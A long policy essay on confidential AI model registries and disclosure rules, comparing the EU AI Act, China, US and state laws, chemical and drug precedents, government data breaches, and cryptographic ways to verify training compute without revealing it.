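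Amodei was less surprised by DeepSeek-V3's cost than investors were, and learned much less from it, because he already knew Anthropic's own costs. In an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars and that DeepSeek-V3's cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in prices.

Governments mostly reacted to the product and its country of origin. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Italy and Australia restricted the app over privacy and security, not the cost of its training.

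The large American technology companies did not cut their spending. In early February 2025, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion that year, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon planned about $100 billion. Meta kept to the $60–65 billion it had announced three days before Nvidia's fall. At least in the short run, DeepSeek's low published cost did not seem to persuade its rivals that they needed fewer chips. But these companies had made most of their plans earlier, and nobody knows what they would have spent if DeepSeek had not published the figure.

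### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted about how many missiles his factories were making. American agencies disagreed widely about the true number, and many politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a dangerous Soviet lead.

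President Eisenhower had reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the country and the pictures showed no large deployment. The flights were secret and their coverage was patchy, so he could not publish the evidence or be sure of it. The first successful US photographic satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights together. In June 1961, the official US estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September it had fallen to between 10 and 25, and later accounts put the real number at about four, which left the United States well ahead.

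The arms race continued after better information ended the fear of a Soviet lead, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech, which showed the Soviet leaders that their bluff had failed. A year later they put missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about why, but one common explanation is that Khrushchev wanted a quick way to offset the American lead.

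Eisenhower's difficulty would also arise with a confidential registry. A government might learn from the entries that an alarming rumour about a company was false, but be unable to correct it without breaking its promise of secrecy. A national registry would not have dispelled fears of a missile gap, because the United States needed to know about Soviet missiles, and a government mainly learns from a registry about developers subject to its own laws.

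Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two countries could each conclude from the same evidence that they were ahead. Training compute is one of the few things about a model that officials could count, but it is a much poorer guide to strength than a count of missiles.

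Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that much of the talk of such a race comes from American technology companies. They see this as another resemblance to past arms races, in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. Chinese leaders may still feel compelled to race if they come to believe that the United States is doing so.

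### Asking rivals to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever others did. Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match that step, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

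Public agreement of this kind is good evidence that the heads of rival companies see speed as a shared problem. It doesn't reliably predict what they would do, because agreeing to admit evaluators is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

Companies could coordinate their pace of development only if each knew, while models were still in training, whether the others were keeping to it. Evaluators working inside the companies could tell them, but a registry entry filed just before release would come too late. The companies would only need someone they trusted to confirm that no rival was moving faster than agreed, whether through larger training runs or better methods. They wouldn't need to see one another's architecture or data.

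Some leaders want to stay ahead of their rivals rather than be reassured about them. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writing in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to. A government with that aim would probably want to keep figures on domestic models from China, even if sharing some of them could help both countries slow down.

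Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research instead. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have been dangerous to Americans too. A developer could likewise give its rivals a better way to test or control a model without disclosing its own model's size, compute or training data.

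## How registries and disclosure laws divide public from confidential information

A government can collect information about an AI model without disclosing it to the developer's competitors. It can also ask for less precise information, give some readers more detail than others, or publish the information only once it is old. Registries and disclosure laws combine these methods differently, so competitors can lawfully learn a fair amount under some and almost nothing under others.

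### A yes or no for the public

McKernon and colleagues would limit both what developers file and who reads it. Developers would leave out exact layer configurations and the sources of training data. They would not have to file a detailed list of hardware, because knowing where the hardware is could help someone plan sabotage or a cyberattack. They would still report the total speed of their clusters and name any cloud company they use. McKernon and colleagues also suggest, less firmly, asking how many chips a developer uses and which kinds. Anyone who knows the total speed and the kind of chip can calculate the number of chips, so a government that wants to hide the number must also leave out the kind.

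Only approved officials could read a registry entry. Everyone else could use a search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. Businesses would need to check this to avoid a fine for using an unregistered model.

Even a search page that only confirms whether a model is registered gives rivals some information. A model must be registered if it passes any one of the thresholds for compute, data or active parameters, so a rival who sees a "yes" learns that the model is large, but not which thresholds it passed. The timing matters more, because developers register before release. If entries were searchable immediately, a rival could search every day for the name of a competitor's next model and learn that a launch was coming. A government could prevent this by making each entry searchable only from the day of release, since customers have no use for it earlier.

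McKernon and colleagues also want governments to share registry information across borders, especially in an emergency. They mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material, which the agency's authorised staff and member states can read. Each government that joined a similar arrangement for AI would give more people access to the information, and some of those governments would have domestic AI companies to support.

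### Asking for more and showing it to fewer

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose protecting confidential information almost entirely by restricting who can read it. Developers would report to government alone. They would describe their architecture, compute, data filtering, training objectives and training techniques for both current and upcoming training runs, and their cybersecurity disclosures would include the locations of data centres.

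Information about risks and safeguards would be shared more widely, with outside experts and with other developers that also filed reports. A report of a dangerous incident, for example, would describe what happened but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Developers could also remove their names from reports that competitors would see, and send information about dangerous capabilities only to the agencies that need it.

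Some facts, however, belong in both groups. Kolt and colleagues concede that a technique for making a model behave as its developer intends can be both a safety measure and a capability. Training on human feedback, which turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, is an example. If a developer had reported that technique to its competitors as a safeguard in 2022, it would have revealed much of what made the product sell. Somebody has to decide which group each such fact belongs in, and Kolt and colleagues do not offer a precise rule for deciding.

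### The EU's graded form

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law in force that covers a model's size, compute and data. Under the Act, each developer of a general-purpose model keeps a technical file and shows parts of it to different readers. The 2023 draft included a public database of model details, which Hadfield and colleagues criticised, but the final Act did not adopt it.

Annex XI of the Act lists what regulators may see, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, data and compute. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, businesses that build products on the model must receive "the architecture and number of parameters", along with the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to curate it. They are not entitled to the compute figure or the amount of data.

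The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that sets a different level of precision for each reader. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can get the most exact figures, while the national authorities that supervise AI products in each member state get rougher ones.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
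|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | Nothing |
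| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Compute to run a benchmark task | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, so the AI Office can get more precise figures for size and compute than the 2024 registry design would require. The size ranges are much wider: 1–500 million parameters, then up to 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion, with a final range for anything larger.

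How much a range hides depends on the model's size. A customer who learns that a model has between 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters knows its size to within a factor of two, a narrower estimate than Li's method of testing models on obscure facts usually gives. For GPT-5.5, which Li puts at 1.5 to 15 trillion, the answer would be "more than 1 trillion", and the customer would learn nothing new. The form therefore gives the most protection to the largest models, which rivals most want to know about.

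Annex XII of the Act entitles customers to the "number of parameters", but the code's form lets a developer give them a range instead, a concession the Act itself doesn't spell out. According to the European Commission's page on the code, the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Under the code's own terms, though, following it is not conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't use the code would have to satisfy the AI Office some other way, and might find it harder to withhold the exact number from customers.

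The form restricts written descriptions less than numbers. All three groups of readers get a general description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words, enough for "a mixture-of-experts transformer with compressed attention" but little more. Regulators can also see about 400 words on the training process and 200 on why the developer made its main choices, neither of which the 2024 design covers. Customers don't get those, but they do get up to about 300 words on how the developer cleaned and processed its data.

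This division between public and confidential information is odd because better data may account for much of the recent progress in AI. An honest account of how a leading developer filters its data could therefore help a rival more than the compute figure, which is kept confidential. But the form requires only a general description, so a developer can write that it removed advertisements and duplicate pages, which every competitor already does. This vagueness protects developers more than restricting who can read the information does.

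Regulators receive this information only on request. Developers must have the file ready when they put a model on the market and keep each version for ten years after that. The AI Office must state which items it wants, its legal basis and its purpose, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. There is therefore no central store of every developer's figures for a spy to steal. But officials may not notice a trend until they have some reason to ask about it, and spotting trends was one of the main reasons for proposing a registry.

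### What the EU publishes

Two documents are open to everyone. The first is a list of the models that the European Commission considers to pose *systemic risk*, meaning they are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and developers must notify the Commission of such models. The Commission must publish the list and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets, according to its *Article 52* page.

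A model's presence on the Commission's list suggests that it passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though the Commission can also add models for other reasons. Rivals learn very little about the leading developers from this, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already used twice that amount in 2022. They would learn more about a smaller developer whose model unexpectedly appeared on the list.

The developer writes and publishes the second document, a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out what it must contain. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. Llama 3.1-405B, trained on about 16 trillion tokens, would be in the top box with models trained on several times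 as many.

The template requires far more detail about sources. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the domains from which they scraped the most material, which for a large company means the top 10%. A developer that had found an unusually good website to scrape might therefore have to reveal it, which is the kind of loss that xAI complained of in California. For data licensed from copyright holders, developers need only say that they have such licences, so a company that had bought an exclusive archive could keep the seller's name secret.

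Europe makes public information about training content that the 2024 registry design doesn't ask developers to give officials, and keeps confidential the numbers the registry was mainly meant to collect, such as parameter counts. The European rules and the registry differ because they have different purposes. Copyright holders need to know whether a developer used their work, and a parameter count wouldn't show that.

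### One model, three readers

The invented model from the earlier calculations has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. Its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens of text, in one pass, with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is too little compute for the 2024 registry or the EU's systemic-risk list, but the EU's documentation rules cover the model. In this example, the developer follows the code.

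| Item | AI Office, if it asks | Business customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "Mixture-of-experts transformer", and about 100 words on the design | "Mixture-of-experts transformer" | Nothing |
| Total parameters | 1.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 500 billion to 1 trillion | Nothing |
| Active parameters | No separate entry | No separate entry | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nothing | Nothing |
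| Amount of data | 2.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens | The public range | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Sources of data | Categories, and about 300 words on how the developer got and chose the data | Categories, such as web crawling | Large public datasets and most-scraped websites |
| Training process | About 400 words | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training time | 20 days and 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> chip-days | Nothing | Nothing |

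A rival reading the public column would learn which websites the developer relied on, but could not estimate the cost of training. If the rival were also a customer, it would learn roughly how much memory the model needs, but not how much the model costs to run.

The customer column is the most worrying because a company that builds products on another developer's model may also train its own. The Act requires customers to keep the information confidential too, but a popular model may have thousands of them. If someone published the size range online, the developer would have little hope of finding out who it was.

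### Working back from a rounded figure

The form doesn't ask for the active parameter count, but anyone who can read the regulators' version can calculate it. Suppose the developer's benchmark task is to generate 100,000 tokens, the example in the form. The invented model needs 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for this task. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so dividing the total by 200,000 gives 50 billion active parameters.

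National authorities get this benchmark figure to the same precision as the AI Office, so they can estimate training compute more precisely than the rounded value they are given. An authority is supposed to know the compute only as "10<sup>24</sup>", which could mean anything from 1 to just under 10 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But it also gets the amount of training data to one significant figure, 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and by six gives 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Allowing for the rounding of both figures, the compute must be between 4.3 and 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which removes most of the uncertainty.

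An engineer could also use the energy figure to estimate the training compute. If each chip draws 1,400 watts, including its share of the cooling, the training run used about 5,800 megawatt-hours. An engineer who guessed that each chip performed between 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would estimate the compute at between 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

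The risk is limited because national regulators don't develop AI and are bound to secrecy. But a government can't choose the precision of each figure separately. If it wants to give a reader only a rough idea of training compute, it must also give only rough figures for energy use and running cost. The version for business customers avoids the problem by leaving out all three.

### Europe's duty of secrecy

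Article 78 of the Act protects the information developers give to authorities. The text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, requires authorities to guard trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. Exceptions drawn from an EU directive on trade secrets cover cases such as whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. *Recital 167*, on the European Commission's website, extends the duty of confidentiality to "all parties involved in the application" of the Act, so that national and EU authorities can trust one another with what they learn.

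There is little experience of how this works. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. It should become clearer over the next year or two how often the office will demand exact figures and what it will do when a developer claims secrecy.

### China's two-part filing

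China started earlier and with a different aim. Rules it announced in 2021 require companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and later rules extended this requirement to generative AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed such rules in 2024, says a company must report its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication.

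The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes part of each algorithm filing and keeps the rest confidential. Its first public list, in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each public entry names the company and the product and briefly describes what the algorithm does and how it works. The regulator does not publish the self-assessment, and its staff have a legal duty to protect trade secrets.

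The published entries don't give parameter counts or training compute, so competitors can learn from them only who has launched what, which they could find in the app stores. Filing after launch also removes the risk of tipping off rivals about a release. A government that wanted to examine models before release would lose that advantage.

China's system shows that a large country can run a register with a public part and a secret part for years while its AI companies compete fiercely. The register exists to control content, so it does not show whether secrecy can protect size and compute figures. A promise of confidentiality also would not reassure a foreign developer much when it comes from a government with a strong interest in helping Chinese companies.

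### An American rule that never took effect

The United States nearly had its own confidential reporting system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies would describe their training activities, their security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of tests that tried to make it misbehave. The order did not list architecture, parameter counts or training data sources. Kolt and colleagues noted that it did not specify exactly what a report had to contain.

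In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and covered training runs planned for the next six months. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who deliberately violates this ban can go to prison for up to a year.

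President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed the rule. The proposal is still useful as a design because it would have given the government notice of a training run before it began, far earlier than a registry entry filed just before release, without collecting the technical description that developers find most sensitive. It was never put into practice, so it is unknown whether it would have kept the reported information confidential.

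### Redaction in state law

State laws now also require some disclosure, mostly of safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Before releasing a new one, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The largest companies must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the parameter count, the exact compute or the architecture.

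A company may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than a bare exemption because readers can see that something is missing and the company has to explain the removal in public. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

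New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes further by requiring developers to register with the state. Like Illinois SB 315, it makes exceptions for trade secrets.

The compute threshold in SB 53 reveals information in the same way as Europe's list. When a company publishes a report because the law requires it, rivals can tell that the model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Any law that imposes a public duty above a numerical threshold will reveal that much. The effect is strongest when the threshold is new and only a few developers are near it, and it fades as others catch up.

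### How older registers do it

Since 2007, the EU's REACH regulation has made some information about chemicals public and kept some confidential. McKernon and colleagues point out that anyone can look up how a registered substance is classified and labelled, while its full composition and manufacturing process stay confidential.

An AI registry could borrow REACH's method of disclosing quantities. The law presumes that publishing the precise tonnage a company makes or sells would harm the company, so the European Chemicals Agency publishes a range instead, such as 10 to 100 tonnes a year or 100 to 1,000. A company that wants to hide even the range has to pay a fee and give reasons, which the agency can accept or reject. In an emergency, the agency can release the protected details if that is essential to protect health or the environment.

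Suppose a government published training compute in tenfold ranges like these. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 would all fall between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Grok 4 would fall in the range above. Readers couldn't tell which of the first three had used the most compute, even though the two OpenAI models differ threefold, but they would learn that xAI had used far more than OpenAI had for either model. The ranges would reveal the most when a developer first moved up to a higher one, because rivals would then know that it had just passed a particular figure.

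Ranges also protect chemical companies better than they would protect AI developers. The published tonnage range covers all the companies that have registered a substance, so when there are several, it is harder to infer how much each one makes. A model usually has one developer, so its range would describe only that developer.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for the timing of disclosure. Under US regulations, the Food and Drug Administration does not normally reveal that a company has applied to sell a new drug until it approves the drug, unless the company has already disclosed the application. After approval, the agency releases a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness but not the manufacturing methods. An AI registry that hid each entry from its search page until launch would follow the same practice.

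The boundary between public and confidential information in drug regulation has also moved, most clearly with the 2007 law on trial results. A developer that files an entry in an AI registry today can't be sure that a future legislature won't move the boundary there too. In the United States, the *Monsanto* decision means that the government might have to compensate the developer if it disclosed information it had promised to keep secret.

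### Who watches the regulator

Confidentiality protects developers from rivals, but it also shields them and the officials who oversee them from public scrutiny. McKernon and colleagues list less public scrutiny among the reasons a private registry would be easier to set up. If a developer files a false compute figure and a poorly staffed agency misses it, no journalist or academic will be able to point it out.

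Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU AI Act for letting officials disclose information only where "strictly necessary", a phrase the Act does not define, while letting companies claim trade secrets with very little evidence. It argues that merely asserting confidentiality is often enough to block access. The rules have hardly been enforced yet, so this argument rests more on the Act's text than on how the AI Office behaves. Still, drug and gas companies have both made liberal use of the secrecy allowed to them, and AI developers have no obvious reason to be more restrained.

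Defenders of confidential reporting can answer that it gets more information to the people who can act on it. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see the Act's different audiences as an application of proportionality, in which sensitive facts go to fewer readers, who must keep them secret. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a guide to EU data protection and AI law, describes an arrangement in which regulators keep what they learn secret, while companies must be forthright with them and may face penalties if they aren't. A developer required to publish everything would write as little as it could, as xAI did in California.

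The public may not need the secret figures either. Knowing that a chatbot has 50 billion active parameters doesn't help someone decide whether to trust it with a medical question. Safety test results would help far more, and they can be published, or shared with independent experts as Kolt and colleagues propose, without disclosing the model's architecture.

I find this answer convincing for architecture and training methods, and much less so for compute.

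Outside researchers use compute figures to measure how fast AI is advancing and to judge whether a law's thresholds still make sense. If a regulator keeps the figures confidential, only the regulator can check its thresholds. Officials could partly solve this problem by publishing each figure after a delay. A compute total published after eighteen months would reveal little about the current race, but a historian or a rival agency could still use it to find out whether the regulator had missed something.

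They could also follow REACH in requiring developers to justify each claim of secrecy. A developer might easily persuade an agency to protect an unpublished training technique, but would have a harder time with the parameter count of a model it had withdrawn two years earlier.

Publishing only industry-wide totals offers limited protection for confidential figures, because so few companies train the largest models. If a regulator published the combined compute of the year's two largest training runs, each of the two developers could subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. With three, each would learn the sum of its two rivals' figures. The public would get only a rough statistic, while the companies best placed to use the information would get something close to the registry entry.

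## How well confidentiality holds, and proof without disclosure

All the confidential designs rely on officials to keep secrets for years, and governments have a mixed record of doing so. McKernon and colleagues cite two US precedents for safe storage: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files on power plants, and a programme that collected security details from high-risk chemical factories. They also cite a failure, the theft of 22.1 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, revealed in 2015. But in January 2024, eight months before their paper appeared, an intruder broke into equipment guarding the chemical programme's database.

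### The personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs human resources for the US government, and in 2014 it held the background checks of people who had sought security clearances. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) gives the order in which hackers stole OPM's data. They first took manuals and perhaps other data that nobody has identified. They copied background checks in July and August 2014, and took 4.2 million personnel records from a connected Interior Department data centre that December. In March 2015 they took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, and OPM noticed less than a month later.

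In June 2015 OPM said it would notify about 4 million people, according to the House Oversight Committee's hearing notice, *OPM* (2015). SecurityWeek (2016) reports that a month later officials added roughly 21.5 million people who had undergone background checks.

Congressional investigators blamed OPM's leaders for a long failure to adopt basic protections such as strong multi-factor authentication, "despite years of warnings from the inspector general" (quoted in Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*). OPM also spent a small fraction of what other federal agencies spent on cybersecurity, according to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016). A registry office could have the same problems, since McKernon and colleagues warn that a government may not have the money to run one properly.

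The attackers had the background checks for about eight months before OPM noticed. Personnel files aren't industrial secrets, but a similar delay would matter for a registry too. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, so a rival could use stolen registry entries long before the developers knew about the theft.

### The chemical programme

The chemical case is closer to an AI registry. Factories that held dangerous chemicals had to report through an online tool to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also helps defend federal networks. On January 19, 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. Four days later, an intruder got into CISA's own Ivanti device. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the intruder installed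 a hidden program that accepts commands over the web and used it several times over two days, until CISA took the system offline.

| Data in the chemical tool | Examples | Closest item in the 2024 AI registry design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial survey | Address, and the amount and concentration of each chemical | Size, compute and token count |
| Vulnerability assessments and security plans | Barriers, alarms, cybersecurity controls and where they are | Measures protecting the model's parameters, training data and source code |
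| Staff vetting | Names and birth dates of 506,191 people | None |

CISA says it found no evidence that the intruder copied any data or got past the Ivanti device. But according to a government notice to Congress, which Senator Grassley (2025) attached to a letter, the tool was antiquated and gave CISA little visibility, so the agency "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA had encrypted the data but kept copies of the keys in the same environment, though it believes the intruder could not have seen them.

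CISA had stopped collecting the vetting data in July 2023 but still held it when the intrusion happened six months later. It gave its first webinar for affected companies five months after that, in late June 2024. A registry could limit this kind of loss by deleting the sensitive parts of an entry once officials no longer need them.

We can't estimate how often governments lose secrets from these two cases, because news coverage leaves out both decades of uneventful storage and thefts that nobody detects. But the cases do show that an agency can't assume that expert staff make its database safe, since CISA itself had issued the warning about the flaws.

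### One database, many entries

A thief who breaks into one AI company gets that company's figures and perhaps its model, which is worth far more. A registry contains every company's figures, though no models. If a break-in costs $10 million and each entry is worth $3 million to the thief, stealing a database of ten entries would be profitable even though stealing a single entry would not.

The full set of entries would also be more useful to a thief than any single entry. With every developer's compute figure and the public test scores, a thief could rank developers by the performance they get from the same amount of compute. Entries updated twice a year would also show which developers are speeding up.

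The description of security measures may be the most dangerous item in the 2024 design because it would help a state steal a developer's model parameters, whereas a token count is of little use to a rival. A government could keep the description out of the database by having inspectors examine the security measures on site and recording only the date and result.

A leak reveals less if registry entries are short and rough. An outsider who knows a data centre's power supply can already estimate the compute of a training run to within about a sevenfold range. If a stolen entry gave compute in tenfold ranges, the outsider could at most work out which part of the sevenfold range was right. With a figure accurate to 10%, the highest possible value would be only about 1.2 times the lowest. A short description of the architecture also gives away little. But rough entries give the regulator less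 information too, so a government should ask for precision only where it has a use for it. Until it needs the full file, it can leave that with the developer, as the EU does.

### Requests, recruits and copies

Anyone could request a federal registry's records under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information that is "privileged or confidential". According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, appeals courts for decades treated business information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

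The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in 2019, in a case about food-benefit payments to individual grocers. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* quotes the ruling that information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A developer that has already published its compute figure could not meet this standard, but a closed developer could, without having to explain how a rival would profit from the figure, which xAI found hard to do in court.

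The ruling lets an agency withhold such records, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*, but does not by itself require it to. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee some harm to a protected interest before withholding a record, and lower courts have disagreed about what that means for business information. A registry law would therefore be safer if it banned release outright.

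Confidentiality is harder to enforce on people than on documents. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself, with little outsourcing, partly to build technical expertise in the civil service. AI companies would be eager to hire officials with that expertise. A former official can't take a database unnoticed, but can easily remember that a competitor used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Keeping entries short therefore protects better against theft than against what officials remember. A waiting period before officials may join a developer would help protect compute figures, which go out of date quickly, but would do less to protect methods. It is unknown how often officials who move to industry pass on technical secrets, because their new employers have no reason to reveal it.

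Each government that receives a copy is another place it can leak from. If each of five governments has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses the data is 14%. Sharing within one government also carries this risk: the OPM attackers took the 4.2 million personnel records from another department's data centre. McKernon and colleagues also suggest mutual recognition, under which one country accepts a registration made in another and needs to know only that the entry exists.

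### Sealing a figure

A regulator can avoid many of these risks by not holding the figure. With a *cryptographic commitment*, the developer runs the figure through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and submits only the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the figure from the string, or find a different figure that produces the same string. If an incident later makes the figure relevant, the developer reveals it and the regulator checks it by running it through the same function and comparing the strings.

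The developer must append a long random number to the data before hashing it. Without that number, a thief could instantly hash all 270 compute totals with two significant figures between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and see which one matched.

A commitment stops a developer from changing its figure later but doesn't show that the figure is true, so it is more useful when combined with a check. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer seals a model's parameters before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file that lets the auditor verify that the sealed model achieved the stated score without seeing its parameters.

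### Checking a compute threshold step by step

Suppose a developer claims that it trained no model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP during a 100-day period. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called *compute accounting*, in which the developer accounts for everything its chips did and shows that none of it belonged to such a run. The figures below are invented.

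First, the regulator counts the chips. The developer has 50,000, which gives 5 million chip-days over 100 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs at least 2.3 million chip-days if no chip can do more than 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A developer with only 20,000 chips could skip the remaining checks, because its chips would give only 2 million chip-days in that time.

Second, the developer divides its chips' time into equal blocks, and seals a record of what happened in each one.

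| Declared use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1.2 million |
| Other training and experiments | 0.9 million |
| Serving customers | 2.6 million |
| Idle or under repair | 0.3 million |
| Total | 5.0 million |

Third, the regulator checks that the total matches the number of chips. Some commitments let the regulator add sealed numbers and check the sum without opening any of them. A further proof can show that no single run is above the limit.

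Fourth, the regulator picks records at random and checks whether they are true. For a block of training, the developer takes the stored parameters and data to a facility that both sides trust. The facility repeats the training and compares the result with the sealed record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this partial workload re-running. The results won't match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which repeats chosen blocks inside protected hardware, allows a small numerical tolerance.

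The regulator needs few checks to catch a large lie. If the run declared at 1.2 million chip-days really used 2.3 million, the developer must have mislabeled at least 1.1 million chip-days, or 22% of the total. If every false record fails its check, 20 random checks would catch the developer more than 99% of the time. Smaller lies take many more checks to catch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that detecting false entries in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence takes 3,200 checks.

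Finally, the registry records "below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP" and keeps the sealed records. A thief would learn only that the compute was below that figure, because the sealed records would look like meaningless strings.

The answer depends on the assumed chip speed. If low-precision arithmetic let each chip perform 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take only 0.8 million chip-days, and the declared run might itself have passed the threshold. The facility would then have to count the operations in the steps it repeats, or the chips could sign measurements of their own work, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes. A developer could also spread a run over two periods, so each record must identify the parameters that training started from.

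The larger gap is chips the regulator doesn't know about, in another country or rented under another name. Even thorough checks at the declared site wouldn't reveal them.

### How far the prototypes have got

Researchers have built or simulated most pieces of this method, but nobody has used the whole of it on a frontier model.

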